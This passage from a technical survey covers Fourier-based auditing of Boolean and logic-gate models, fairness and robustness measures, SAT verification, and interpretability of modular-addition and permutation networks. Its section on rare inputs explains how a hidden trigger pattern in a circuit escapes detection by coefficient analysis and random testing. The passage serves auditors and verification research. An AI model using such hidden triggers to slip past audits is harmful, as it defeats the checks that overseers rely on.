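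For example, take four inputs and the function x₂x₄, which is XNOR, and change its output on one of the 16 rows. The coefficient on x₂x₄ falls from 1 to 7/8, and the other 15 coefficients become ±1/8. A search for coefficients of at least 1/2 drops any bucket with energy below 1/4:

| Split on | Energy of sets without it | Energy of sets with it | Bucket kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.875 | 0.125 | without x₁ |
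| x₂ | 0.063 | 0.813 | with x₂ |
| x₃ | 0.781 | 0.031 | without x₃ |
| x₄ | 0.016 | 0.766 | with x₄ |

The search ends at x₂x₄ after testing eight buckets. With 40 inputs and one dominant coefficient, it would test 80 buckets instead of a trillion coefficients.

The method depends on being able to estimate a bucket's energy without knowing the coefficients inside it. Suppose the search has dealt with the first k inputs, and the bucket contains the sets that include exactly the inputs S among them. The auditor draws random values z for the remaining inputs and two independent lists of random values, y and y′, for the first k. The energy of the bucket is the average of

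f(y, z) · f(y′, z) · χ_S(y) · χ_S(y′).

For a fixed z, the average of f(y, z)χ_S(y) over y is the sum of f̂(S ∪ T)χ_T(z) over all sets T of the remaining inputs. Because y and y′ are independent, the whole expression averages to the square of this sum. By Parseval's identity, the average of that square over z is the sum of the squared coefficients in the bucket.

The energies add up to 1, so at most 1/θ² buckets can have energy θ² or more at any stage. This keeps the search short, but each estimate has to be accurate to a fraction of θ². For 40 inputs and θ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a total of about 380 million queries for 99% confidence, if all the buckets at each stage share the same queries. That is far fewer than the 1.1 trillion rows of the truth table. But the number of queries grows as 1/θ⁴, so with θ = 0.01 reading the whole table would take fewer.

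An auditor who knows an upper limit L on the L1 norm can stop at coefficients of size ε/L. As the section on the L1 norm showed, dropping all smaller coefficients loses energy of at most ε and leaves at most L²/ε terms. The sign of the remaining sum then matches f on all but at most a fraction ε of inputs, because the squared error is at least 1 wherever the sign is wrong.

### Random examples and the L1 norm

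The bucket test requires chosen queries, because the two examples in each pair must match on every input in z. At the first split of a 40-input function, two random examples would match on the other 39 inputs about once in 550 billion pairs. An auditor who has only a record of past decisions therefore cannot run the search.

This difference affects what the L1 norm can guarantee. Damera and colleagues write that the norm is an upper bound on the number of random examples needed to learn a gate to constant accuracy. Parity functions are a counterexample, because each has norm 1 but there are 2^n of them. Each example supplies at most one bit, so identifying an unknown parity takes about n examples, and a wrong guess matches the true parity on only half of the inputs. For ternary gates, the claim fails even with two inputs. The gate that always outputs Unknown has norm 0, but a learner still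 needs examples to identify it.

Up to a constant factor, nL²/ε² random examples are enough to approximate any Boolean function of n inputs with L1 norm L to a mean squared error of ε. A correct bound includes n because the same sample has to estimate all 2^n coefficients accurately enough, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of 2^n.

An auditor can sometimes need fewer random examples than chosen queries. For 40 inputs, about 26,000 random examples are enough to identify every coefficient of at least 0.1 with 99% confidence, while the search takes 380 million queries. But using random examples requires a lot of computation, because the auditor would have to check about a trillion candidates against the sample. With chosen queries, the auditor can discard most of the candidates in large groups.

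An exact parity function allows a shortcut, because each example gives a linear equation and solving about n of them identifies the set of inputs. A few exceptions to the parity are enough to make this method fail, since each wrong equation corrupts the solution. Cryptographers have built schemes on the assumption that no efficient algorithm solves the noisy version of the problem. The bucket search handles exceptions easily, as in the example with one altered row.

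### Pavlov's tests with 16 inputs

Pavlov's 16-input tests from the previous section covered majority, a parity function and a comparator. Each method produced a mask in which each weight was −1, 0 or 1. Plain random sampling reached 72% accuracy on majority and 58% on the comparator. The method labelled Goldreich–Levin did no better than guessing on any of the three functions, with 48% on parity, 47% on majority and 46% on the comparator.

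These results provide little information about the real search, because the formula printed for the Goldreich–Levin method multiplies each sample by an extra parity function over a random set of inputs. Averaged over those random sets, the extra factor is 0 on every row except the one where all inputs are +1. The estimate therefore averages ±1/65,536 for every coefficient, whatever its true value. A real bucket search would have found the parity function in at most 32 bucket tests because, unlike Pavlov's search, it does not limit the number of inputs in a term.

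Majority should have been easy for plain sampling too. Each single-input coefficient is 0.196, the constant term has the same magnitude, and all other terms with up to three inputs are below 0.02. With 10,000 samples per coefficient and the cut-off of 0.1 that Pavlov mentions, rounding would keep only the 17 larger terms, and the resulting mask computes majority exactly. The 72% must therefore come from some other detail of the procedure. Estimation was also unnecessary at this size, because separate samples for each of the 697 candidate terms would take about seven million evaluations, over a hundred times the number of rows in the truth table.

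### Protected attributes, noise and Shapley values

Ajarra and colleagues give the example of a model that approves or refuses health insurance based on age, income and health. Let A be the applicant's age group, coded as ±1. On uniformly random inputs, the difference between the two groups' approval rates is f̂({A}), the coefficient on age alone. The influence of A is the total energy of all terms that include it, and it measures how often changing only a person's age group would change the decision.

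These two measures of fairness can give opposite results. If the model approves applicants exactly when A matches some other feature, it is an XNOR gate. Both age groups then have an approval rate of 50%, so f̂({A}) is 0, but changing an applicant's age group would always reverse the decision. Comparing approval rates in past records would not reveal this dependence on age.

An auditor can measure either quantity without a Fourier search. To estimate the influence of age group, the auditor submits random applicants in pairs that differ only in age group and counts how often the decision changes. About 26,500 pairs are enough to find the influence to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. The same approach works for random noise, where the probability of a changed output can also be computed from the coefficients with the formula derived earlier. The search is worth doing when the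 auditor does not know which combinations of features to test, for example if age matters only together with postcode and occupation.

Fourier coefficients also give Shapley values, a common way to divide the credit for a single decision among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. Here the players are the inputs. The worth of a group of inputs is the average output when they keep their actual values and all the others are random. Randomising an input makes every term that contains it average to 0, so a term f̂(S)χ_S(x) counts only when the group includes all of S. Shapley's rule divides such a payment equally among the members of S, which gives

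φ_i(x) = Σ_{S∋i} f̂(S)χ_S(x) / |S|.

For AND with x True and y False, the term x/2 contributes 1/2, y/2 contributes −1/2, and xy/2 contributes −1/2, which is split equally between x and y. The Shapley value of x is therefore 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and that of y is −1/2 − 1/4 = −3/4. They sum to −1/2, which is the output (−1) minus the average output (−1/2).

If an auditor has found only the large coefficients, and the missing terms have energy ε, the mean squared error of each Shapley value over random inputs is at most ε. The squared error for a particular applicant can be far larger. Shapley values also do not measure sensitivity. In a parity of 20 inputs, each input has a Shapley value of ±1/20, although flipping any one of them reverses the output.

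### A test of Fourier-based auditing

Ajarra and colleagues built an auditor that searches for large Fourier coefficients and uses them to estimate robustness, individual fairness and group fairness without access to the model's internals. Robustness here is the probability that noise changes a decision, individual fairness is a similar measure for people with similar features, and group fairness is the difference in approval rates between groups. According to their analysis, estimating robustness or individual fairness to within an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε samples, and estimating group fairness takes on the order of 1/ε², apart from factors that depend on the confidence level and the coefficients found.

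The first experiment on robustness and individual fairness used 1,000 samples from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The table gives the average error of the Fourier auditor and of plain random sampling. Each feature flips with probability (1 − ρ)/2, so a smaller ρ means more noise.

| Property and method | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, sampling | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.299 |
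| Robustness, Fourier | 0.016 | 0.078 | 0.139 |
| Individual fairness, sampling | 0.036 | 0.309 | 0.248 |
| Individual fairness, Fourier | 0.029 | 0.047 | 0.092 |

The Fourier auditor has the lower error in every case, but the errors for plain sampling are suspiciously high. A probability estimated from 1,000 independent samples has a standard error of at most 0.016, so an average error of 0.333 cannot be due to chance. One possible reason is that the sampling method drew from the space of possible inputs, while the true values came from the dataset. The robustness formula also gives a correlation, not a probability of change. The correlation is 1 for a model that never changes its decision, and the probability of change is (1 − correlation)/2.

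For group fairness, the Fourier auditor had a lower error than sampling for all nine combinations of three datasets and three kinds of model. The improvement ranged from large (0.006 compared with 0.077 for logistic regression on COMPAS) to negligible (0.120 compared with 0.127 for a random forest on a drug-use dataset). Some of these figures may be copying errors, because two of the three models have identical results on COMPAS and on a dataset of student grades.

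Ajarra and colleagues' equation for group fairness can't be right either. If half the applicants belong to each group and the decision copies the protected attribute, the true difference in approval rates is 1, but the equation gives √6, or about 2.45. The experiments therefore provide only weak evidence that Fourier auditing beats direct sampling.

Ajarra and colleagues do address one weakness of the standard coefficients, which describe a model only on uniformly random inputs. They apply the Gram–Schmidt process to the parity functions, using the distribution of the real data. But the new basis can hide a model's use of a feature that other features determine. In one of their examples, the third feature always equals the product of the first two, so every basis function that would involve it becomes 0. If that feature were the protected attribute, a model that used it directly would have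 no coefficient for it.

### Behaviour on rare inputs

Suppose a circuit behaves normally unless 40 particular input bits match a secret pattern, when it flips its output. The pattern appears in a fraction 2^(−40) of the truth table's rows, about one in 1.1 trillion, and the flip changes f(x)χ_S(x) by 2 on each of them. Each Fourier coefficient is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all rows, so none can change by more than 2^(−39), or about 2 in 10^12.

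The L1 norm does not reliably reveal the trigger either, because adding the trigger can at most triple it. The altered function is the original multiplied by a function that is −1 on the pattern and +1 elsewhere, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. The second function is the negation of an AND of 40 inputs, some of them negated, so its norm is just below 3.

Anyone who knows the pattern can activate the trigger on the first attempt, but finding it by comparing the circuit with a trusted copy on random inputs would take an average of 1.1 trillion tests. At a million tests per second, that would take about 13 days. An 80-bit pattern would take about 38 billion years at the same rate.

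Similar gaps can remain in tests of honest designs. Pavlov tested the 64-bit adder from the previous section on 6.5 million random inputs, found no errors, and described the approach as retaining "formal guarantees through statistical verification". This result shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 4.6 × 10^(−7). The adder has 2^128 possible input pairs, so more than 10^32 of them could still give wrong answers. A carry that starts at the lowest bit and passes through all the others occurs on average once in 2^65 random pairs, so the tests almost certainly never included one.

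Low degree can rule out such rare exceptions. If two Boolean functions of degree at most d differ, they differ on at least a fraction 2^(−d) of inputs. The proof subtracts one expansion from the other and picks a remaining term with the most inputs. However the other inputs are fixed, that term's coefficient stays the same, so the difference is nonzero for at least one setting of the term's own inputs, which have at most 2^d settings. For degree 10, about 4,700 random tests would detect any difference with 99% probability. The auditor first has to prove the limit on degree. Four layers of two-input gates guarantee that each output unit has degree at most 16, but the final choice between classes combines thousands of these units and has no such limit.

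Uniform inputs can also be the wrong ones to test. Damera and colleagues use three thresholds to encode each of an image's 3,072 colour values as three features. If each feature is a bit that records whether the value exceeds one threshold, only four of the eight combinations are possible, since a value above the highest threshold is also above the other two. A uniformly random setting of all 9,216 bits would represent a possible image with probability 2^(−3,072). An average over uniform inputs would therefore measure the network's behaviour almost entirely on inputs that never occur.

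### Proofs from solvers

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a logical formula and either finds inputs that make it True or proves that none exist. To check whether two circuits are equal, an auditor can give them the same inputs, combine their outputs with XOR and use the solver to check whether the result can be True. If the solver proves that it cannot, the circuits agree on every input. A solver works from the structure of the circuit, so it can find a trigger even if random inputs would rarely set it off.

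Logic gate networks suit this method because, once hardened, they are already logic circuits. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) encodes fairness and robustness as formulas for a solver. The fairness test checks whether two copies of the network can reach different decisions when their inputs differ only in the protected attribute. The robustness test does the same for inputs that differ by at most a set distance.

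One of the small networks in a talk by Lampert (2026), in *Weightless Networks for Verification and Control*, shows why the proof is useful. Its fourth output is

(x₃ AND NOT (x₄ OR x₅)) OR NOT (x₄ OR x₅).

The input x₃ appears in the formula but never affects the output, which is True if x₄ OR x₅ is False, and False otherwise. A solver would prove this. An exact Fourier transform would too, because every coefficient on a term with x₃ would be 0. Random testing could only show that the influence of x₃ is small. If flipping x₃ never changed the output in 1,000 random tests, its influence would be at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

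The robustness test has to leave out uncertain decisions. Any classifier that uses more than one class must change its answer somewhere, and two inputs on either side of the boundary can be almost identical. The networks have several output bits for each class, so the winning class's share of the True bits can serve as a measure of confidence. The formula then requires a stable decision only where confidence is above a chosen level.

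The experiments used five tabular datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records, with between 7 and 16 features. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, for a total of at most 900 gates. Lampert says the method works if the networks are "reasonably small". The largest ternary network in the CIFAR-10 experiments had more than 500 times as many gates as the largest of these networks.

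SAT is NP-hard, and a solver may fail to finish even on the kind of problem it was specialised for. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reports that, for one family of circuit-equivalence problems, neither the baseline solver nor any of three versions specialised for that family solved any of the six validation problems.

When a solver finds a violation, anyone can check it by running the circuit on the inputs the solver returns. A report that no violation exists is harder to check, unless the solver also writes a proof that a separate program can verify. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) takes this approach for neural networks with two-valued weights and signals.

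The table matches some audit questions to the methods that suit them.

| Question | Suitable method | What the answer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Are two circuits of up to about 28 inputs equal? | Compare truth tables | Every input |
| Are two larger circuits equal? | SAT solver | Every input, if the solver finishes |
| How often does a protected attribute change the decision? | Random pairs of inputs | The average over the inputs sampled |
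| Can the attribute ever change the decision? | SAT solver | Every input, if the solver finishes |
| Which combinations of inputs matter most? | Coefficient search | Large coefficients on uniform inputs |

A solver needs the circuit, so an auditor who can only submit queries is limited to sampling and the coefficient search. An auditor with access to the circuit can also add conditions to the formula to exclude impossible encodings, which avoids the problem with uniform inputs.

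*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes how to correct a violation once it has been found in a controller made of lookup tables, which repeatedly chooses actions for a vehicle or another physical system. The method divides the possible states into cells and calculates which states the system could reach at each step, erring on the side of including too many. If one of those states is unsafe, the method looks for a different action in the cell just before it. Sometimes that is too late, as when a car is already going too fast to stop, so the method works backwards until it finds a step where another action keeps the system safe.

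The repair changes the controller's action only in the cells that need it. Kresse and colleagues used it to repair unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks, including driving and docking. If the method cannot find a safe sequence of actions, it returns "unknown", because it may have included states that the real system would never reach. Such a local repair would be hard to make by adjusting Fourier coefficients, because changing one row of a truth table alters all 2^n of them.

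## Sparse spectra in ordinary neural networks

Most neural networks contain no gates or lookup tables. Their units compute weighted sums of real numbers, so their design doesn't determine which functions to expand or which basis to use. Researchers have still found sparse spectra in some of these networks after training, most clearly in small ones that do arithmetic. Arithmetic tasks of this kind have so few possible inputs that researchers can check an explanation on every input.

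### The Fourier basis for addition mod p

Addition mod p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so 8 + 6 = 2 mod 12. For an odd number p, any function of an integer x mod p is a weighted sum of p basis functions: the constant 1, and the pair cos(w_k x) and sin(w_k x) for each frequency k from 1 to (p − 1)/2, where w_k = 2πk/p. Each pair places the integers on a circle, and k sets how far apart neighbouring integers are. The basis functions are the real counterparts of the complex characters used earlier for p = 3, where the sine is x and the cosine is q(x), apart from scaling.

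In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to add mod 113. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network stores a list of 128 numbers for each integer, so each position in the list is a function of the integer and has a Fourier expansion. After training, only six of the 56 frequencies had sizeable coefficients, and the later layers used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

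Nanda and colleagues inferred the following method. For each of the five frequencies w, the network looks up the cosine and sine of wa and wb. The later layers then combine them by the school identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For each of the five frequencies, the last layer gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some of the wrong ones. With frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. But the wrong answers that score close to 1 differ from one frequency to the next. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

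This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network in ways that should be harmless if the account is right, and in one way that should be fatal:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only ten directions in the neurons' output (a sine and a cosine for each key frequency) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
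| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73. The key frequencies are therefore sufficient and necessary for this network, and the rest of its spectrum is noise that slightly worsens its performance.

The spectrum also showed that the network was gradually forming a general method before its accuracy on new pairs improved. The network fitted its training pairs early but failed on new pairs for thousands of steps, then improved abruptly, a pattern known as grokking. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the scores, the loss began to fall well before the jump. Until then, memorised answers had obscured the general method's effect on the full scores.

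*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that networks with weights limited to two or three values tend to learn Fourier methods for modular addition similar to those of the full-precision network. However, they looked less interpretable than that network because of added noise.

### The same circles, two methods

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add mod 59. One kind learned its attention, which controls how much each input contributes, in the usual way, while the other used constant attention. Both arranged the integers in circles, so their stored lists had the same kind of sparse spectrum, but Zhong and colleagues argued that the two compute the sum differently.

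They call the method that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock, because it adds angles as one does when reading a clock. It has to multiply cosines and sines together. The alternative, the Pizza, only averages the two points on the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The average lies along a direction that depends on a + b, which is enough to identify the answer. Its length depends on a − b, and it shrinks to almost nothing when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. The scores become

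|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

compared with cos(w(a + b − c)) for the Clock.

The extra factor makes it possible to test which algorithm a network uses. In the network with constant attention, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b. For a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A second test compared how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two stored lists. The responses should be identical under the Pizza algorithm but different under the Clock. The similarity between the responses was 99% with constant attention and 33% with learned attention.

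The 75% shows that a formula can explain most of the variance in a network's scores without being the one the network follows. The two formulas have a correlation of 0.90, so a suitably scaled Clock formula would explain 81% of the variance even in a network that followed the Pizza exactly. Someone who had considered only the Clock could easily have accepted it.

### How the two methods look now

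*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one general procedure. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates that are close together on its circle, and the network combines several frequencies to single out one candidate. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for addition mod n, a number of random frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer from the others. The number of frequencies in the networks they trained grew at the same rate.

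Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock does not arise in practice. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group. If every neuron in a group gives a and b the same phase, the inputs depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, and computing that sum is the first step of the Pizza. They found this pattern in hundreds of networks with constant and with learned attention. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a Clock, they found that two dimensions of the Pizza type accounted for more than 99% of the variance within a frequency group.

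This evidence covers only the neurons' inputs, so the two kinds of network can still differ in their final scores. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in the scores. It could have explained only 81% if the scores had followed the Pizza formula. Whether the two kinds of network use the same method therefore depends partly on which layer one compares.

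A calculation shows how the Pizza's factor can arise without any attention at all. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that in networks with one hidden layer, each neuron settles on a single frequency w and a phase φ, and the phase of its output weights is twice the phase of its input weights. If a neuron squares its input, its contribution to the score of c is proportional to

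(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² · cos(wc + 2φ).

The phases of the neurons that share a frequency spread evenly around the circle. Averaging over φ leaves

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Pizza formula with its first factor squared. One neuron alone gives a noisy score, and the noise cancels only across the group. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

They also say that the network approximates a "flawed indicator function", meaning one that does not quite isolate the correct answer. The flaw shows up when one expands the formula as

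½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

and adds up all the frequencies. For p = 23, the correct answer a + b scores 5.25, and two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, score about 2.4 each when a and b differ. Every other answer scores −0.5. The correct answer still wins, and the formula predicts which wrong answers come closest.

These networks are sparse in a different sense from Nanda and colleagues' transformer. With p = 23 and 512 neurons, each neuron used one frequency, but together they used all 11. An L1 norm computed for each neuron would therefore not distinguish a network that uses five frequencies from one that uses all of them. McCracken and colleagues report that the number of frequencies falls sharply when the network has a second hidden layer or learns its own vector for each integer.

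Neurons do not always learn a single frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that each neuron converges to one component of the Fourier transform with probability 1 from a random start. The theorem covers networks that square their inputs and train on the complete table of answers. Two months later, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) showed that training a single neuron on modular addition does not in general produce a single frequency, even under several natural training procedures. The neuron can still have Fourier structure in these cases, spread over more than one frequency.

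### Multiplying permutations

The longest dispute over a sparse spectrum concerns networks that combine permutations. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and performing two reorderings in succession gives another reordering. The result can depend on which comes first, unlike in addition, so the Fourier transform needs matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that the product of two matrices is the matrix of the combined permutation. The irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones, take the place of frequencies. The simplest are a constant and the sign, which is +1 for permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. Another, called the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices.

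Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found a very sparse spectrum in a network with one hidden layer. Its stored lists used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, 16 from the standard representation and one from the sign representation. Two functions, one per representation, explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and using only these functions lowered the test loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up a matrix for each permutation, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with each possible answer's matrix.

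Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a particular set of permutations, such as those that put object 1 in position 5. The neuron's two inputs cancel exactly when the answer is in the set, so if the neuron fires, the answer is not in the set. There are 25 combinations of object and position, enough to identify any of the 120 permutations. In group theory, these sets are called cosets, equal-sized blocks that partition a group. Apart from the sign, Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices.

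Both accounts fit the sparse spectrum. A function that is constant on each coset has nonzero Fourier coefficients only for certain representations, so neurons that detect cosets would have sparse spectra even if the network did not multiply matrices. To separate the two accounts, Stander and colleagues altered the networks. Removing the neurons that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Replacing each neuron's usual response, which is 0 for negative inputs, with the absolute value of its input kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. They had expected this improvement because a neuron would then respond whenever its inputs failed to cancel. They argue that the matrix account does not predict it.

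In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network uses a small set of vectors that the permutations rearrange, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one ordered pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. A different representation of the same dimension needs at least ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons. This explains why networks learn it less often, which Chughtai and colleagues had observed but matrix size could not explain.

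Wu and colleagues used a stricter test of the explanation than altering the network. They built an idealised copy of the network from the explanation, and the copy's symmetry allows a program to check all the inputs at once. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the copy's. For any input where the copy's lead for the correct answer exceeds this distance, the real network must also be right. This proves a lower limit on the network's accuracy, which is high only if the explanation fits the network closely.

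The method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to test every input. For about half of the networks, it gave a lower bound of 0%, although their true accuracy was 100%. Many of these networks did not fully match the explanation. For example, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. A similar program based on cosets alone proved nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that such a failure may result from a loose proof or a poor explanation.

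They also repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. Such experiments can refute an explanation, but passing them supports it less than it appears to.

### Interactions between words in a prompt

Nobody can tabulate a large language model's outputs for all inputs, but one can expand its behaviour around a single prompt. *SPEX* (2025) treats each word of the prompt as an input with two values, kept or masked. The model's output is then a function of the mask, provided it is a single number, such as the score for a particular answer. This function is expanded in the same parity functions as a logic gate. The inputs can also be whole documents or image patches.

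One example in *SPEX* is "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six words and so 64 masks. Suppose a model rates the sentence +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and the rating depends only on "never" and "fails". The sentence is praise with both words kept, but masking either one alone could turn it into criticism, and masking both could make it praise again. With +1 for a kept word and −1 for a masked one, this function is the product of the two inputs, or XNOR, so neither word has a nonzero Fourier coefficient of its own. If a masked word counts as absent, each word's Shapley value is also 0, because masking one word lowers the rating by 2 when the other is kept and raises it by 2 when the other is masked. Someone looking only at the Shapley values would therefore conclude that neither word affects the rating.

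Such interactions are hard to find because the number of possible ones grows quickly with the length of the prompt. A prompt of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor to SPEX that aims to use fewer runs of the model, reports that one earlier framework for scoring interactions could handle at most about 20 features, while SPEX can handle about 1,000.

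This is only possible if few of the coefficients are large, as a sparse Fourier transform assumes. A simplified version starts with ten coin flips with values ±1 and sets the state of each word to the product of its own random subset of the flips. The 1,024 outcomes give 1,024 masks. On these masks, every parity function of the words reduces to a parity function of the ten flips, so all 2^1,000 coefficients fall into 1,024 groups, and an ordinary fast transform computes the total of each group. If only 30 coefficients are large, most of them will be in a group with no other large coefficient.

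The next step is to identify the words in each large coefficient's term. Reversing the state of one word in all 1,024 masks flips the sign of a coefficient exactly when its term includes that word. Doing this separately for each word would take about a million runs of the model. If no important term has more than five words, an error-correcting code can identify the words with 50 reversals, each applied to many words at once, for a total of about 52,000 runs. Noise in the outputs would raise this number.

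This differs from the bucket search, which splits the terms on one input at a time. Both methods need to choose their inputs, and both work well only when a few coefficients hold most of the energy. *SPEX* reports experiments in which the output of deep networks, as a function of the mask, was sparse and of low degree. Sparse here means that most coefficients are close to 0. An exact expansion would usually still have many small terms.

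One can check a recovered expansion by predicting the model's output for new masks. On uniformly random masks, the mean squared error is the energy of the missing terms plus any error in the estimated coefficients. But these masks produce text very unlike the original prompt. For a 1,000-word prompt, more than 99% of them keep between 450 and 550 words, so an accurate expansion mainly describes how the model responds to text with about half its words missing.

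Good predictions would also reveal little about the mechanism, because the expansion depends only on the outputs, and very different computations can have the same expansion, as the earlier comparison of circuits showed. The expansion can show that "never" and "fails" act together in this sentence, but not which parts of the network combine them or whether they would act together in another sentence.

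Activation Spectroscopy, a related method from January 2025, looks for large coefficients of neurons inside a network. Pavlov describes it as the first direct use of the Goldreich–Levin search on neural networks and says it deals with two problems. The first is that the search needs random inputs, which may look nothing like the data the network normally receives. The second is that coefficients can be redundant when features are linked, as in the earlier example of a feature that always equals the product of two others.

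### The pull towards low degree

Training also shapes the spectrum. Pavlov cites a 2023 paper by Gorji and colleagues as proof that neural networks favour low-degree terms of the Walsh–Hadamard expansion, and that this makes them generalise worse on Boolean functions. To counter this, Gorji and colleagues add a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective that helps the network learn higher-degree coefficients.

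An L1 penalty on the spectrum of the whole network could have this effect, because the L1 norm ignores degree. The penalty would be small for a parity of ten inputs but large for a big collection of low-degree terms that merely fits the training examples. Ignoring degree makes the norm a poor guide to what people find simple, but it would be useful here. Such a penalty is meant to improve predictions, and success would not show that anyone can read the resulting network.

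The other results Pavlov cites are consistent with a bias against high degree. In 2022 Barak and colleagues showed that networks can learn a parity of a few inputs by slowly amplifying the right term, with no visible progress until a sudden jump, much like the modular addition networks. Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that gradient descent fails to learn parities with a standard network of one hidden layer. A parity has only one nonzero coefficient, so a sparse spectrum does not make a function easy to learn.

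Paul, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Walshness*, propose a measure that takes degree into account. They study networks that represent the state of a quantum system by giving a number ψ(s), called an amplitude, for each setting s of n two-valued inputs. After scaling the energies of the coefficients of ψ to add up to 1, they treat them as the probabilities of drawing each set S of inputs. The Walshness is

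W_α = (1/α) · log E[e^(α|S|)],

where E is the average over this draw and α > 0 sets how heavily large sets count. As α approaches 0, W_α becomes the average size of a set, which for a ±1-valued function is the total influence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the degree.

A low Walshness W_α guarantees that a network of moderate size can represent the state. By Markov's inequality, the terms with more than q inputs hold at most e^(−α(q − W_α)) of the energy. With α = 1 and a Walshness of 3, terms with at most eight inputs hold more than 99% of it. The number of such terms is polynomial in n, and a network can compute each one by multiplying inputs in pairs. But if the units apply a polynomial of fixed degree, a state whose average set size grows in proportion to n needs a network depth that grows at least like log n.

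Paul and colleagues also trained the same small network, with two hidden layers of six units, on three simple states. The table compares their spectra and gives the Walshness for α = 1, divided by the number of inputs.

| Amplitudes | Nonzero coefficients | Walshness per input | Final error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every setting | 1 | 0 | Lowest |
| Nonzero for one setting only | 2^n | 0.62 | Middle |
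| Parity of all n inputs | 1 | 1 | Highest |

Walshness puts the three in the right order, but sparsity ranks parity the same as the constant and makes the middle state look by far the most complex.

The ranking depends on the basis, as it did for ternary gates. A quantum state can be described in many bases, and changing the basis separately for each input can turn any of these three states into the constant state, which has a Walshness of 0. Paul and colleagues therefore search for the basis with the lowest Walshness before training. For a standard model of a magnet, networks trained in that basis reached a lower error than networks trained in the usual basis.
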